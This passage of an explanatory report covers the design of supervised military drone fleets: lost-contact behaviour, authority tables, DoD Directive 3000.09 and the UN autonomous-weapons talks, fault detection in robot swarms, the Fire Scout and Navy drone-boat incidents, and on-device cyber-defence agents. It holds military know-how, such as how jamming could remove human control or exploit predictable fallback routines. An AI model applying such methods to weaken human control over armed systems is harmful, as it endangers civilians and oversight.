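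As contact gets worse, it is reasonable to give a drone more authority over actions that keep it safe, such as an emergency landing, since nobody else can act. Giving it more authority over actions that could harm other people would let an enemy remove human control by jamming the link. For example, if drones could cross a border on their own whenever they lost contact, an enemy could jam them, feed them false positions and cause an international incident. Taking authority away also has a drawback, because the enemy can then use jamming to stop the drones from doing something useful, but for a border crossing that is clearly the smaller problem.

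### Return, hold, land or continue

Lost-contact behaviour is what designers program a device to do when its link to the supervisor fails. The device can return to base, hold its position, continue its task, or go into a safe state, which is a condition, such as landed or anchored, in which a failed device does least harm. Each of these behaviours can be dangerous in some circumstances.

Returning to the launch site after losing contact gets the drone back and takes it away from the jamming. But it can lead the enemy to the launch site, and a straight route back may cross a hill or a busy air route. The drone also needs enough charge and a reliable estimate of its position, and an enemy who is jamming its radio may well be jamming its satellite navigation too.

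Returning is most dangerous when many drones do it at once, for example after a satellite network such as Starlink fails. If 60 drones return together and the launch area can take one every 30 seconds, the last will wait half an hour to land, which is longer than the drones' batteries lasted in the OFFSET exercise.

**Holding** works for short gaps in the link. It works much less well under jamming, because a drone that circles inside the jammed area may never regain contact, and while it circles it drains its battery and is an easy target for the enemy. A boat that stops its engine to hold position can drift onto rocks or into a shipping lane.

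**Landing or anchoring** saves power, and landing also ends the risk of a mid-air collision. But a drone could come down on a road or among people, and anyone nearby can take it. A ground vehicle that stops on a narrow road can block the convoy behind it, and a boat can't anchor where the water is too deep.

**Continuing the mission** is often the most useful behaviour for a reconnaissance drone that loses contact, because it can watch a road without a constant link and deliver its stored images later. But the drone will follow its old plan even if a commander has since called a ceasefire or sent friendly troops into the area, which could be disastrous if the drone is armed.

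A designer can combine these behaviours. In the example fleet, a drone could continue for the first 2 minutes without a signal, then fly back to the last place where it had good contact and circle there for 5 minutes. If it still had no signal, it would go to a landing site the supervisor had assigned it before launch, with different sites for different drones so that they didn't all arrive together. If at any point the drone had only enough charge to reach a landing site with its 3-minute reserve intact, it would go there immediately.

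An enemy who learns this sequence can exploit it. If the drones always leave after 7 minutes of jamming, the enemy can easily drive them away and may wait for them at the landing sites. Varying the timings and the sites would help, but would make the drones harder for the supervisor to predict.

### The Fire Scout incident

All of this assumes that the drone carries out its lost-contact behaviour. On 2 August 2010, operators in southern Maryland lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that the US Navy was testing. Its designers had programmed it to return to its airfield if the link failed, but it instead flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered restricted airspace within 40 miles of the city. After about half an hour, the operators regained contact through another ground control station and ordered it back to base, where it landed safely. The Navy blamed a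 software fault and grounded its Fire Scouts.

An authority table for this helicopter would have had "return" in the column for lost contact. The helicopter instead did something closer to "continue", which nobody had chosen. Choosing "hold" or "land" might not have helped, because the same faulty software might have failed to carry out those orders too. The Navy's explanation leaves it unclear whether the software failed to detect that the link was down or detected it and failed to turn the helicopter back. The first fault would call for a better test for lost contact, and the second for a better response to it.

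The operators recovered the helicopter because they had a second way to reach it. At about 46 miles an hour, the speed those figures imply, it could have flown another 40 miles in under an hour. An independent monitor would have been a useful backup because it can enforce a boundary without a link, by forcing a landing when the main software goes wrong.

The Fire Scout's operators also had only one aircraft to watch. Someone supervising 100 drones might take several minutes to notice that one was flying the wrong way, and at 46 miles an hour a drone covers almost 4 miles in 5 minutes. The incident is a good reason to test lost-contact behaviour by cutting the link in flight before trusting it in a fleet, although a single case involving an early test aircraft doesn't show how often that behaviour fails today.

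### The completed table

The rules for the six actions could now look like this:

| Action | Good contact | Intermittent contact | Lost contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a frozen camera | Standing permission | Standing permission | Standing permission |
| Land at an approved site with a failing battery | Standing permission; report at once | Standing permission; report when possible | Standing permission; report when possible |
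| Cover the area of a neighbour that has landed | Veto, 20-minute deadline | Veto, if the station confirms the warning | Ruled out |
| Follow a convoy up to 5 km outside the assigned area | Start at once; supervisor can recall | Start once the station confirms the warning | Only the 10 drones chosen before launch |
| Erase radio and image codes after landing at an unapproved site | Veto, 2-minute deadline | Standing permission | Standing permission |
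| Cross an international border | Approval | Approval, with an expiry time | Ruled out |

Only the rules for the camera and the battery are the same in every column. In both cases the drone has most of the information it needs, and a human would add little. Covering for a neighbour is riskier without contact, because a drone can't tell whether its neighbour has landed or has only lost its radio. Several drones might also move to fill the same gap and open new ones elsewhere.

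Rules can conflict. Suppose a failing drone has lost contact, and the only approved landing site within reach is just over the border. One rule allows the landing and another forbids crossing the border. The designer has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, and here it should be the border rule, even if the drone has to land in an empty field on its own side. The drone also needs a margin for error. If jamming could throw off its position estimate by a kilometre, it should turn back at least a kilometre before the border.

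The table should also change as people learn from using the fleet. If the supervisor has approved the last 200 requests of one kind without changing anything, that action may be suitable for a veto or standing permission. But those approvals are good evidence only if the supervisor was really checking the requests.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

None of those six actions involves force. The US military's main policy on armed machines is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It exempts unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the example fleet. It also exempts cyber capabilities, which would exclude cyber-defence agents. Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to this one.

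Whether an armed drone counts as autonomous depends on who selects its targets. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A drone ordered to destroy a particular formation of six tanks would therefore be semi-autonomous, but one ordered to destroy any tank of a certain model would be autonomous.

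The design of either kind must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike. Standing permission to attack can satisfy the directive if senior officials accept that people exercised enough judgement when they set the limits.

#### Failures and lost communications

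The directive's definition of failure covers human error, software faults, cyberattacks, jamming, false signals, degraded communications and situations that nobody anticipated. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failure. Here, "minimise" means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, which need not be the lowest possible, while the weapon still does its job. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level.

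The 2012 edition barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from starting to select its own targets after losing contact. The 2023 text has no separate rule for lost communications, but its definitions have a similar effect, because a weapon designed to select its own targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode and would normally need senior approval.

A more general rule requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else to stop or get further input from an operator. A weapon that has lost contact can't get that input, so it must stop if it can't finish within those limits. The rule doesn't prohibit an autonomous weapon from continuing to attack without contact while it stays within them, but whether it may do so depends on what the reviewers approved.

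Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Some weapons are exempt, including certain defensive ones that attack objects, not people, under an operator's supervision. These can protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, or protect drones and uncrewed boats that are already deployed.

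To count as supervised, however, a system must let its operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. One supervisor with 100 armed drones and a 5-minute queue would struggle to do that, so such a fleet seems unlikely to qualify for the exemption unless each drone's requests reached someone much faster. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review.

Outside experts disagreed more about whether the 2023 revision of the directive was enough than about what it changed. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called it the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original directive. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision made the review process much clearer but added no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change and considered the directive an inadequate response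 to the legal and ethical risks.

#### Changes since January 2023

The directive may already have changed again. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the resulting deadline of 3 September 2026, so anyone applying the directive would need to check for a newer version. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported that the update was meant to reflect AI's growing abilities, and that the same memo called for AI systems to respect the chain of command.

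In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a separate document, a new version of its doctrine on choosing targets, which suggests that US policy may be moving towards more autonomy. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a report by Bloomberg, which had obtained the doctrine, it describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the authority table, this would be a move from approval towards a veto. The doctrine justifies the move by the need for speed, and states that future wars and adversaries' own progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

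A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine is about the future. But human monitoring offers little protection if the person has too many systems to watch or loses contact with them.

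### The campaign for binding limits

The main opposing view is that governments should agree on legally binding limits instead of leaving the matter to each military's policy. In 2018, Kott expected people to control munitions on the future battlefield, but this assumed that combatants would comply with a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and no such ban exists.

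Supporters of a treaty start from the problem of permission given in advance. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. International humanitarian law requires the parties to a war to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that these rules are difficult to follow if nobody can predict or limit what the weapon will do. The UN human rights office also warns that armed groups and criminals could get hold of weapons that target people.

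Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The Red Cross has a similar position. Under their proposal, an authority table would list any autonomous attack on a person as "ruled out" in all three columns, however good the link.

Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, senior officials could approve such a weapon. Both sides worry about unpredictable weapons, and the directive's limits on time and area address that worry. A commander can foresee nearly everything a weapon might hit if it searches a small stretch of empty sea for 10 minutes, but far less if it searches a town for a day without contact. The harder disagreements are about whether a machine should ever select a person as a target, and whether a government should be able to change its own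 limits. The 90-day order to revise the directive shows how quickly a government can set out to change them.

However, a treaty would be hard to enforce, because a software change that outsiders couldn't see might let a drone that had needed approval for each strike select its own targets. Anews notes that public information often doesn't show how much humans were involved in an attack. Inspectors would probably need access to the software and the records of each mission, which few militaries would want to give.

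#### The latest UN talks

The most recent negotiations ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026, at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked it.

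The members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

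Support for limits extends to countries that have a strong use for the weapons. Ukraine, which is using drones on a huge scale in its war, was among the countries that supported or were open to a binding protocol, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua.

The new mandate requires the experts to produce a text, rather than just keep talking. But decisions still require consensus, and the countries that opposed binding rules this year can oppose them again in 2028. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of some of this year's formal sessions, and that some observers and former military officials think governments should be ready to negotiate outside the UN framework. That would let willing countries agree much sooner, but a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel wouldn't bind some of the countries most likely to build large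 armed fleets.

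## Detecting faults and recovering from them

A drone with a perfect radio link can still have a worn motor or mud on its camera. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) defines a failure as a robot's inability to do its job and a fault as the underlying cause. For example, dirt in a motor is a fault that can lead to a failure when it stops the robot from moving. Ideally, a drone deals with a fault before it causes a failure, or at least before the failure harms the rest of the fleet.

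The drone uses its control loop to detect faults and recover from them. Designers can divide this work into six steps: detect the fault, diagnose it, contain it, recover, hand the task to another device, and report.

### From detection to report

Suppose a motor on one of the 100 reconnaissance drones is wearing out. (All figures for this fleet are illustrative.) The simplest way to detect the wear is to set a limit, such as an alarm when the motor passes 90°C, but a worn motor might run at 80°C for weeks without setting off the alarm. A more thorough method is a self-test before take-off, in which the drone spins each motor in turn and measures the current it draws. The drone can't do this in the air because it needs every motor to fly.

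In flight, the software can compare the drone with a model of a healthy one. If the model predicts 12 metres a second at a given power and the drone reaches only 9, it may have a fault or may be flying into a headwind. Comparing it with nearby drones helps to distinguish the two. If they are using 10% more power than usual and this one is using 30% more, wind explains only part of the increase. This comparison doesn't work when all the drones have the same fault, for instance after a bad software update.

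The extra power could mean a worn motor, a chipped propeller or a current sensor that reads too high. The drone must identify the cause, because a restart might fix the sensor but won't repair the propeller. O'Keeffe (2019), in *Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms*, noted that earlier work on fault tolerance in swarms had left out diagnosis.

Some faults leave no time for a full diagnosis. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which a short circuit cuts the thrust of one motor on a six-motor drone by 40%. Within 50 milliseconds, an independent monitor on its own hardware matches a sudden turn with a spike in current. By 100 milliseconds, it has limited the drone's speed and switched it to flying on four motors. The other drones receive notice of the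 problem by 200 milliseconds and take over its search area by 500.

The 100-millisecond deadline comes from how fast the drone tips over. Beyond about 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians, it can't recover. In their example of a 10-kilogram drone, the uneven thrust produces an angular acceleration of 120 radians per second squared, so:

time available = √(2 × 0.52 ÷ 120) = 0.093 seconds

That is slightly less than the 100 milliseconds the design allows. Giacomossi and colleagues give a range of 80 to 150 milliseconds and leave the exact value for hardware tests, since nobody has yet built or flown the design. The design is meant for drones of more than 10 kilograms. Small drones like those in the example fleet couldn't carry the extra hardware, so they would have to rely on simpler protection. A supervisor couldn't react in time to protect either kind of drone.

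For slower faults, the drone can try the mildest remedy first. If its camera stops sending images, it requests them again, then restarts the camera, then switches to a spare if it has one. If none of this works, it can still relay other drones' messages. The designer needs to limit the number of attempts, because a camera that freezes every five minutes may recover after each restart, but the drone still misses whatever passes while the camera is down. Three restarts in an hour might reasonably count as a failure.

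A drone that can't do its task has to pass it to another drone. In the six-motor design, each drone broadcasts whether its navigation, propulsion and communications are normal, degraded or failed. The drones then bid for tasks, and the lowest bid wins. A drone with a degraded motor bids infinity for any task that needs agility, so it never wins one, but it adds only a small penalty to its bid for hovering as a radio relay.

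*Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues, 2026) simulated an auction of this kind with eight small drones searching 64 squares for one target. When a drone reported a battery fault, the software released its squares and the nearest drones usually won them. The drones found the target in 99 of 100 runs without faults, 97 with one failure and 93 with two. Two failures lengthened the average search by 71%, from 223 to 382 seconds. Reassigning the work took 13 to 18 seconds on average, much longer than the half-second in the six-motor design. These times are probably optimistic, because the faulty drones announced their own faults and a central program ran the auctions without radio delays.

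The example fleet would reassign roads far more slowly, because its authority table gives the supervisor 20 minutes to object before one drone covers for another. A designer might shorten that delay for busy roads.

In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems*, Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues (2022) describe a system, developed for OFFSET, that needs no reassignment when a robot fails. The operator shades the important areas on a map, and each robot divides its time among them in proportion to their importance, allowing for where the others have already been. If a robot drops out, the rest keep following the same map and cover it more slowly. The paper demonstrates this in simulation with up to 50 robots. But a robot with a broken camera would presumably still count as having covered the ground it crossed.

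Finally, the drone should report what failed, what it has done about it, what it can still do and what it needs. A message such as "Motor 3 weak, speed limited, returning to base, needs new motor" is far more useful than an error code. The report can also go straight to the maintenance crew, so the supervisor doesn't have to pass it on.

### Repairs that still need people

Self-repair in today's fleets mostly means restarting software, switching to spares and reassigning work. O'Keeffe's 2025 paper notes that current robots generally can't repair themselves or each other in the field, and that the extra parts needed to do so could cost too much for many uses. People still have to change batteries, fit propellers and patch hulls.

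How many people depends on how often the machines fail. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, used an average of eight hours between failures, from a two-year study of 13 robots. That figure is more than 20 years old and modern drones may do much better, but it gives a sense of scale. If each of the 100 drones fails after eight hours' work on average and is then out of service for two, the share available is:

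8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 80%

So 80 drones are working at any time, and 10 of them fail every hour. If each repair takes half an hour of hands-on work, repairs keep five people busy, in addition to the people changing batteries.

A drone can be easier to deal with if it comes home before it breaks. O'Keeffe tested this in a simulation of wheeled robots that collected items while dirt built up in their motors and sensors. In most settings, the robots collected the most items if they turned back when a part's condition had fallen to between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 0. Robots that turned back sooner wasted time on unnecessary trips, and those that turned back later worked slowly and risked not getting home.

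The alternative to early return was to shut faulty robots down where they stood and send replacements. The abandoned robots became obstacles and sometimes blocked whole corridors. With a realistic fault detector, robots that returned early collected at least 64% more than those using shutdown in nearly every setting, but the detector's timing suited early return. Against shutdown with ideal timing, early return ranged from 16% worse to 50% better. It did far worse with five robots that needed each other to navigate, because five were too few for that navigation method to work properly. A crashed drone doesn't obstruct those still flying, so drones would gain less from early return in that respect, but returning early could keep a faulty drone out of enemy hands.

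### The false-alarm problem

A check can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose each of the 100 drones checks itself once a minute, and one check in 1,000 gives a false alarm. The fleet then runs 144,000 checks a day and raises 144 false alarms. A supervisor who spends one minute on each false alarm would spend 2.4 hours a day on them.

In the queue model, six extra requests an hour take the supervisor's load from 50 to 56 and raise the average wait from 5 minutes to 14. If each drone ran separate checks on its battery, motors, camera, navigation and radio, all with the same error rate, the fleet would produce 720 false alarms a day, or 12 hours' work.

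False alarms also make real ones harder to believe, so a supervisor who has just dismissed many false alarms may well dismiss a real one. If the fleet has 10 real faults a day and the checks catch them all, only about one alarm in 15 is real.

Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but makes faults harder to detect. If the readings from healthy motors follow a bell curve, an alarm set 3.1 standard deviations above the average goes off by chance once in 1,000 checks. Raising the limit to 3.7 cuts this to about one in 10,000, or 14 false alarms a day. But the share of checks that miss a fault rises from 18% to nearly 40% if the fault raises the reading by 4 standard deviations, and from 86% to 96% if it raises the reading by 2. A serious fault that lasts will probably set off the alarm a minute or two later, but a slight one could go unnoticed for much longer.

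The software could instead wait for two alarms in a row. If false alarms are unrelated to each other, this leaves about one a week. But many have lasting causes, such as cold weather or low sun, and if half of all false alarms recur at the next check, 72 a day remain. Waiting also delays the response by a minute, which is significant when a drone's failing battery leaves it only 3 minutes to spare, and it misses faults that come and go within that minute. Checking again after five seconds would shorten the delay but be more likely to repeat the same error.

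Requiring two different sensors, such as current and temperature, to agree removes false alarms caused by one bad sensor, but it also misses any fault that only one of them can detect.

When a remedy causes little disruption, the drone can apply it and report only if the alarm returns. If each of the day's 144 false alarms triggered a 20-second camera restart, the fleet would lose 48 minutes of footage out of 2,400 drone-hours. Restarts can hide a fault that is slowly getting worse, so the drone should record every restart.

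A designer can set the alarm sensitivity separately for each fault. Landing unnecessarily wastes some time, but missing a failing motor may mean losing the drone, so motor alarms should be sensitive. An alarm for a smudged lens can wait for a second or third reading.

### Why a partly failed robot can be worse than a dead one

*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) examined whether a large fleet of similar machines can lose a few without much harm. It studied a swarm of robots that keep together by radio, move towards a beacon and surround it, and considered how six kinds of fault would affect five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the group, 9 had minor effects and 6 had serious effects.

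A robot that lost all power did the least harm, because the others treated it as an obstacle and went around it. Robots that couldn't drive but still had working radios caused serious problems, because the others tried to stay in contact with the stranded robot, which held the group back.

Winfield and Nembrini also tried a simple reliability formula:

reliability = (1 − p)^N − q^N

N is the number of robots, p is the chance that a robot loses only its motors and becomes an anchor, and q is the chance that it fails completely. The group fails if any robot becomes an anchor or if every robot fails completely. With p at 0.1% and q at 10%, a group of three or four robots is the most reliable. Adding robots makes total failure less likely but an anchor more likely, and at 100 robots reliability falls to about 90%. They warned against taking the optimum literally, since a group that small couldn't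 surround the beacon. Their simulations also suggested that a group could sometimes pull free of an anchor.

Bjerknes and Winfield timed this with 10 real robots, using a related method in which the robots sensed each other by infrared. They ran each case 10 times.

| Failed robots | Average time for the group to leave them behind |
|---|---|
| None (for comparison) | 328 seconds |
| One, completely dead | 387 seconds |
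| Two, completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One, with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
| Two, with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds; the group reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

They called this escape "self-repair", although the group repaired nothing. It left the failed robot behind, sometimes with healthy ones still circling it.

Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated how larger groups would fare. A larger group is wider and moves more slowly, so its escape time grows in proportion to its size, at about 88 seconds per robot. A group of 40 would need 59 minutes. If each robot fails on average once every eight hours, four or five would fail in that time. Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that the group could cope with losing only 10%, or four robots, so its chance of success is about 50%. For 100 robots, the same calculation gives a chance of almost zero.

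More reliable robots make much larger groups possible. Increasing the time between failures from 8 hours to 24 raised the largest group with 90% reliability from 20 robots to 70.

All the results for more than 10 robots are extrapolations. They assume that every failure is of the worst kind, and they apply to only one way of moving as a group. Bjerknes and Winfield accepted these limits but argued that a single counterexample disproves the claim that swarms are always robust.

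How far the result applies to the example fleet depends on how closely the drones work together. Most of the time, each one watches its own roads and can't hold the others back. But a partly failed drone can still do more harm than one that has failed completely. A neighbour can take over from a drone that crashes, but a drone whose lens is covered in mud may keep flying its route and reporting no problems, so no other drone takes over and its roads go unwatched.

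*Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) describes a good test of whether a swarm would do better without a faulty robot. The experimenter runs 25 robots, one of them faulty, then runs 24 healthy ones and compares how well the two groups perform.

Recent studies have more often tested failures in which a robot drops out completely. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), real robots reorganised after several had failed, and could replace even the robot that was leading them, as could 65 robots in a simulation. But when a flying robot failed, it landed at once. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) also treats failed robots as unavailable. Both are evidence that a swarm can survive losing members, but not that it can cope with faulty members that remain in it.

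Large groups can still be the better choice. *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) simulated robots that fail more often in larger groups because each robot has to be smaller. When the failure rate rose slowly with group size, groups of 1,000 consistently covered more ground than a single robot, while small groups eventually fell behind. When it rose faster, robots failed sooner. The model assumes that the single robot never fails, which biases the comparison against groups, but it also leaves out anchoring, which biases it in their favour.

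### How robots detect faults in each other

A robot may not detect its own faults, so researchers have looked for ways for other robots to detect them. The simplest is a heartbeat, a short message that each device sends at regular intervals. In *LAEI* (2026), a coordinating "mothership" watches for missing heartbeats and divides a lost drone's work among the rest. In war, however, jamming can block heartbeats from a working drone, and a drone with mud on its lens will still send them normally.

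Robots can also watch how their neighbours behave. In *Bugs with Features* (2025), robots measure each other's speed by camera and treat any that fall behind as faulty, so that a stopped robot can't hold the group in place. This needs no radio, but drones spread over a district would rarely see one another, and one that had slowed down to look at a convoy might seem broken. In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016), robots use internal models to compare what a neighbour is doing with what it should be doing.

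Robots can also vote on which of them is faulty. *Improved Swarm Engineering* (2020) cites tests on real robots in which voting identified the faulty one with high accuracy, even when the whole group changed its behaviour. Voting requires enough robots, though, and most of them must be healthy. O'Keeffe's detector, which compares each robot with the rest, needs at least five robots to be reliable.

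A rule that waits for two alarms is most likely to miss faults that come and go. In *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025), robots set up backup radio paths before a fault occurs, then compare the information that arrives by different paths. If it doesn't match, they reroute their messages until the fault clears. In tests where robots had to hold a formation, this method detected faults accurately with few false alarms. The backup paths probably increase radio traffic, which a unit trying to stay hidden may not want.

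### Two failures in the Subterranean Challenge

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, teams sent robots underground to find objects such as backpacks and phones, with one human supervisor per team. Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023) describe the final in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*. Their team, MARBLE, used two wheeled robots and two four-legged ones for an hour and came third.

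After almost 37 minutes, the hardware of one wheeled robot failed. Three minutes later, a legged robot slipped on a rock, fell over and lost track of its position. The two failures reduced fleet utilisation from 92% to 73%. Four robots running for 60 minutes would provide 240 robot-minutes. Staggered starts took away about 20, leaving 92%, and the failures took away another 43, leaving 73%. This average understates the loss, because half the fleet was out of action for the last 20 minutes.

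Neither robot recovered. The team concluded that the wheeled robot's computer needed better protection from vibration, which engineers would have to add before the next mission. For the legged robot, the team suggested software that would let it stand up and reset its position estimate by itself. That would be self-repair, as long as the fall hadn't broken anything. The other two robots could carry on because the team had designed each one to explore independently.

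Even with four robots, the supervisor had to intervene by remote control five times, for 18 minutes in total. Two of these interventions led to eight of the team's 18 points. If 100 robots needed help at the same rate, they would occupy seven or eight supervisors full time. That estimate is probably too high for the example fleet, because exploring underground is harder than watching roads from the air. But Biggie and colleagues limited their fleet to four so that the supervisor could deal with problems properly.

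Their software could also raise false alarms about objects, not just faults, so it told the supervisor about an object only after detecting it in several video frames. The supervisor scored five of the 18 points by spotting objects on video that the software had missed, and a stricter filter would make such misses more likely.

### The Navy's drone-boat accidents

In the US Navy's tests off California in 2025, a problem with one boat twice endangered others. On 23 June, a BlackSea drone boat suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat towing it. The support boat's captain was thrown into the water but declined medical attention after being rescued. In July, a Saronic drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix its software, a BlackSea drone boat hit its side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to a Reuters investigation carried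 by TRT World.

A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. After the collision, the Pentagon paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software. The Navy kept using the BlackSea model, which spent 450 hours on patrol during the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Marine Link. Hours on patrol don't measure how often the boats failed or needed help.

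#### The stalled boat

A boat can detect a stall by comparing the speed its software has set with its actual speed from satellite positioning, which should take only a few seconds. It should then announce that it can't manoeuvre and give its position and direction of drift. Crewed ships that can't manoeuvre show two red lights at night or two black balls by day.

The announcement has to reach the other boats directly. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* describes the operators trying to diagnose the stall when the other boat hit, so they evidently knew about it. At an illustrative speed of 30 knots, a boat covers about 150 metres in 10 seconds, so a warning relayed by a busy operator may come too late.

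A software fault that stops a boat could also stop it from sending a warning. A separate beacon with its own battery would help, and so would a rule that other boats keep well away from any boat whose heartbeat signal has stopped. The moving boat should also have detected the obstacle with its own radar or cameras and announced that it was stopping or turning. The published accounts don't make clear why it didn't avoid the collision.

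#### The towed boat

DefenseScoop, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025), reported that the towed boat received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Maritime Executive attributes the command to a human participant. The engine may therefore have been working properly. A temperature limit, a self-test and a comparison with a healthy engine could all have missed the fault, which was that the engine started while the boat was under tow.

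To catch this, the boat needs a record that it is under tow. The crew could set a towing mode before attaching the line. In that mode, the boat would refuse any command to start its engine and report the refusal to the sender and the towing crew. A physical switch that disconnects the engine would be safer, because it would work even if the software was wrong.

If the engine started anyway, the boat should cut it at once and sound an alarm, without waiting for a supervisor.

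## Responding to a security breach without an analyst

If a drone's camera freezes every few minutes, it may have a loose cable, or it may be running an enemy's malware. Restarting the camera often fixes a bad connection for a while, but malware may survive the restart, and meanwhile the drone may be sending false reports to neighbouring drones.

In an office network, each computer sends its logs (records of logins, file changes and network traffic) to a central site. Software there picks out suspicious patterns, and analysts decide what has happened and order a remedy, such as disconnecting a machine or restoring it from a backup.

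Every step of this needs a communication link, which the enemy may be jamming. The supervisor is a poor substitute for an analyst, because few supervisors are security specialists and the one in the queue model takes 5 minutes on average just to open a request. The drone could save its logs for analysis after the flight, but this leaves the malware active for the rest of the flight.

Theron, Kott and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems*, point out that technicians can fully check an isolated system only when it is connected at base. They would keep analysts for office systems, and for command systems in peacetime. They want cyber-defence agents on the devices themselves for weapons, sensors, communications and command systems in combat.

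### The parts of a cyber-defence agent

The most detailed design comes from a NATO research group that worked from 2016 to 2019. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes the parts such an agent would need and how they would fit together. The design assumes some malware will get in, and the agent's job is to find and defeat it. Separate monitoring software handles worn motors and other physical faults.

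| Component | Job |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Collects data about the device and about the agent itself |
| World state identification | Compares the data with known patterns to decide whether something is wrong |
| Planning | Works out possible responses |
| Action selection | Ranks the responses by cost, speed and risk, and picks one |
| Action execution | Carries out the response and checks its effects |
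| Collaboration and negotiation | Exchanges information with other agents or people and agrees joint plans |
| Learning | Uses past results to improve the other components |
| Goals management | Adapts the agent's goals to circumstances, such as combat or maintenance |
| Self-assurance | Should show that the agent itself can be relied on; the group left the definition to later research |
| Stealth and security | Hides and protects the agent from malware |
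| World model | Describes the device, the agent and known threats, in normal and damaged condition |
| Current state and history | Records what is happening now and what happened before |
| World dynamics | Predicts what an action will do, for example that closing one connection will shut down the intercom |
| Goals | Holds the rules that define the agent's mission and limits |

The first five components form the control loop described earlier, with planning split into two steps. The last four hold the knowledge the loop uses.

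Separating planning from action selection lets the agent treat similar evidence differently in different circumstances. In one of the group's examples, a vehicle is parked at base and the attack is known and can't do much harm, so the agent can leave a fake password file for the intruder to find, which may help identify who is behind the attack. If the vehicle is in combat and a system file has changed, the agent immediately restores the file from a backup.

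The agent also needs to run somewhere safe from malware, which can switch off ordinary antivirus software or feed it false information. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) therefore proposes separating the agent from the operating system it protects at the hardware level. The agent would still have to run on the same device, because it couldn't inspect the device's files from elsewhere on the network.

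A designer could split the components among several specialised agents, but losing one of them might disable the rest. A master agent could control simpler ones, but losing the master might disable them too. For the 100 reconnaissance drones, the safest arrangement is probably a complete agent on each computer that needs protection, able to work alone and to cooperate when the link allows. A complete agent needs a lot of processing power for a small drone. Théron and Kott's *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019) lists the trade-off between an agent's abilities and its host's computing power among 12 unsolved problems.

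### One intrusion, from detection to report

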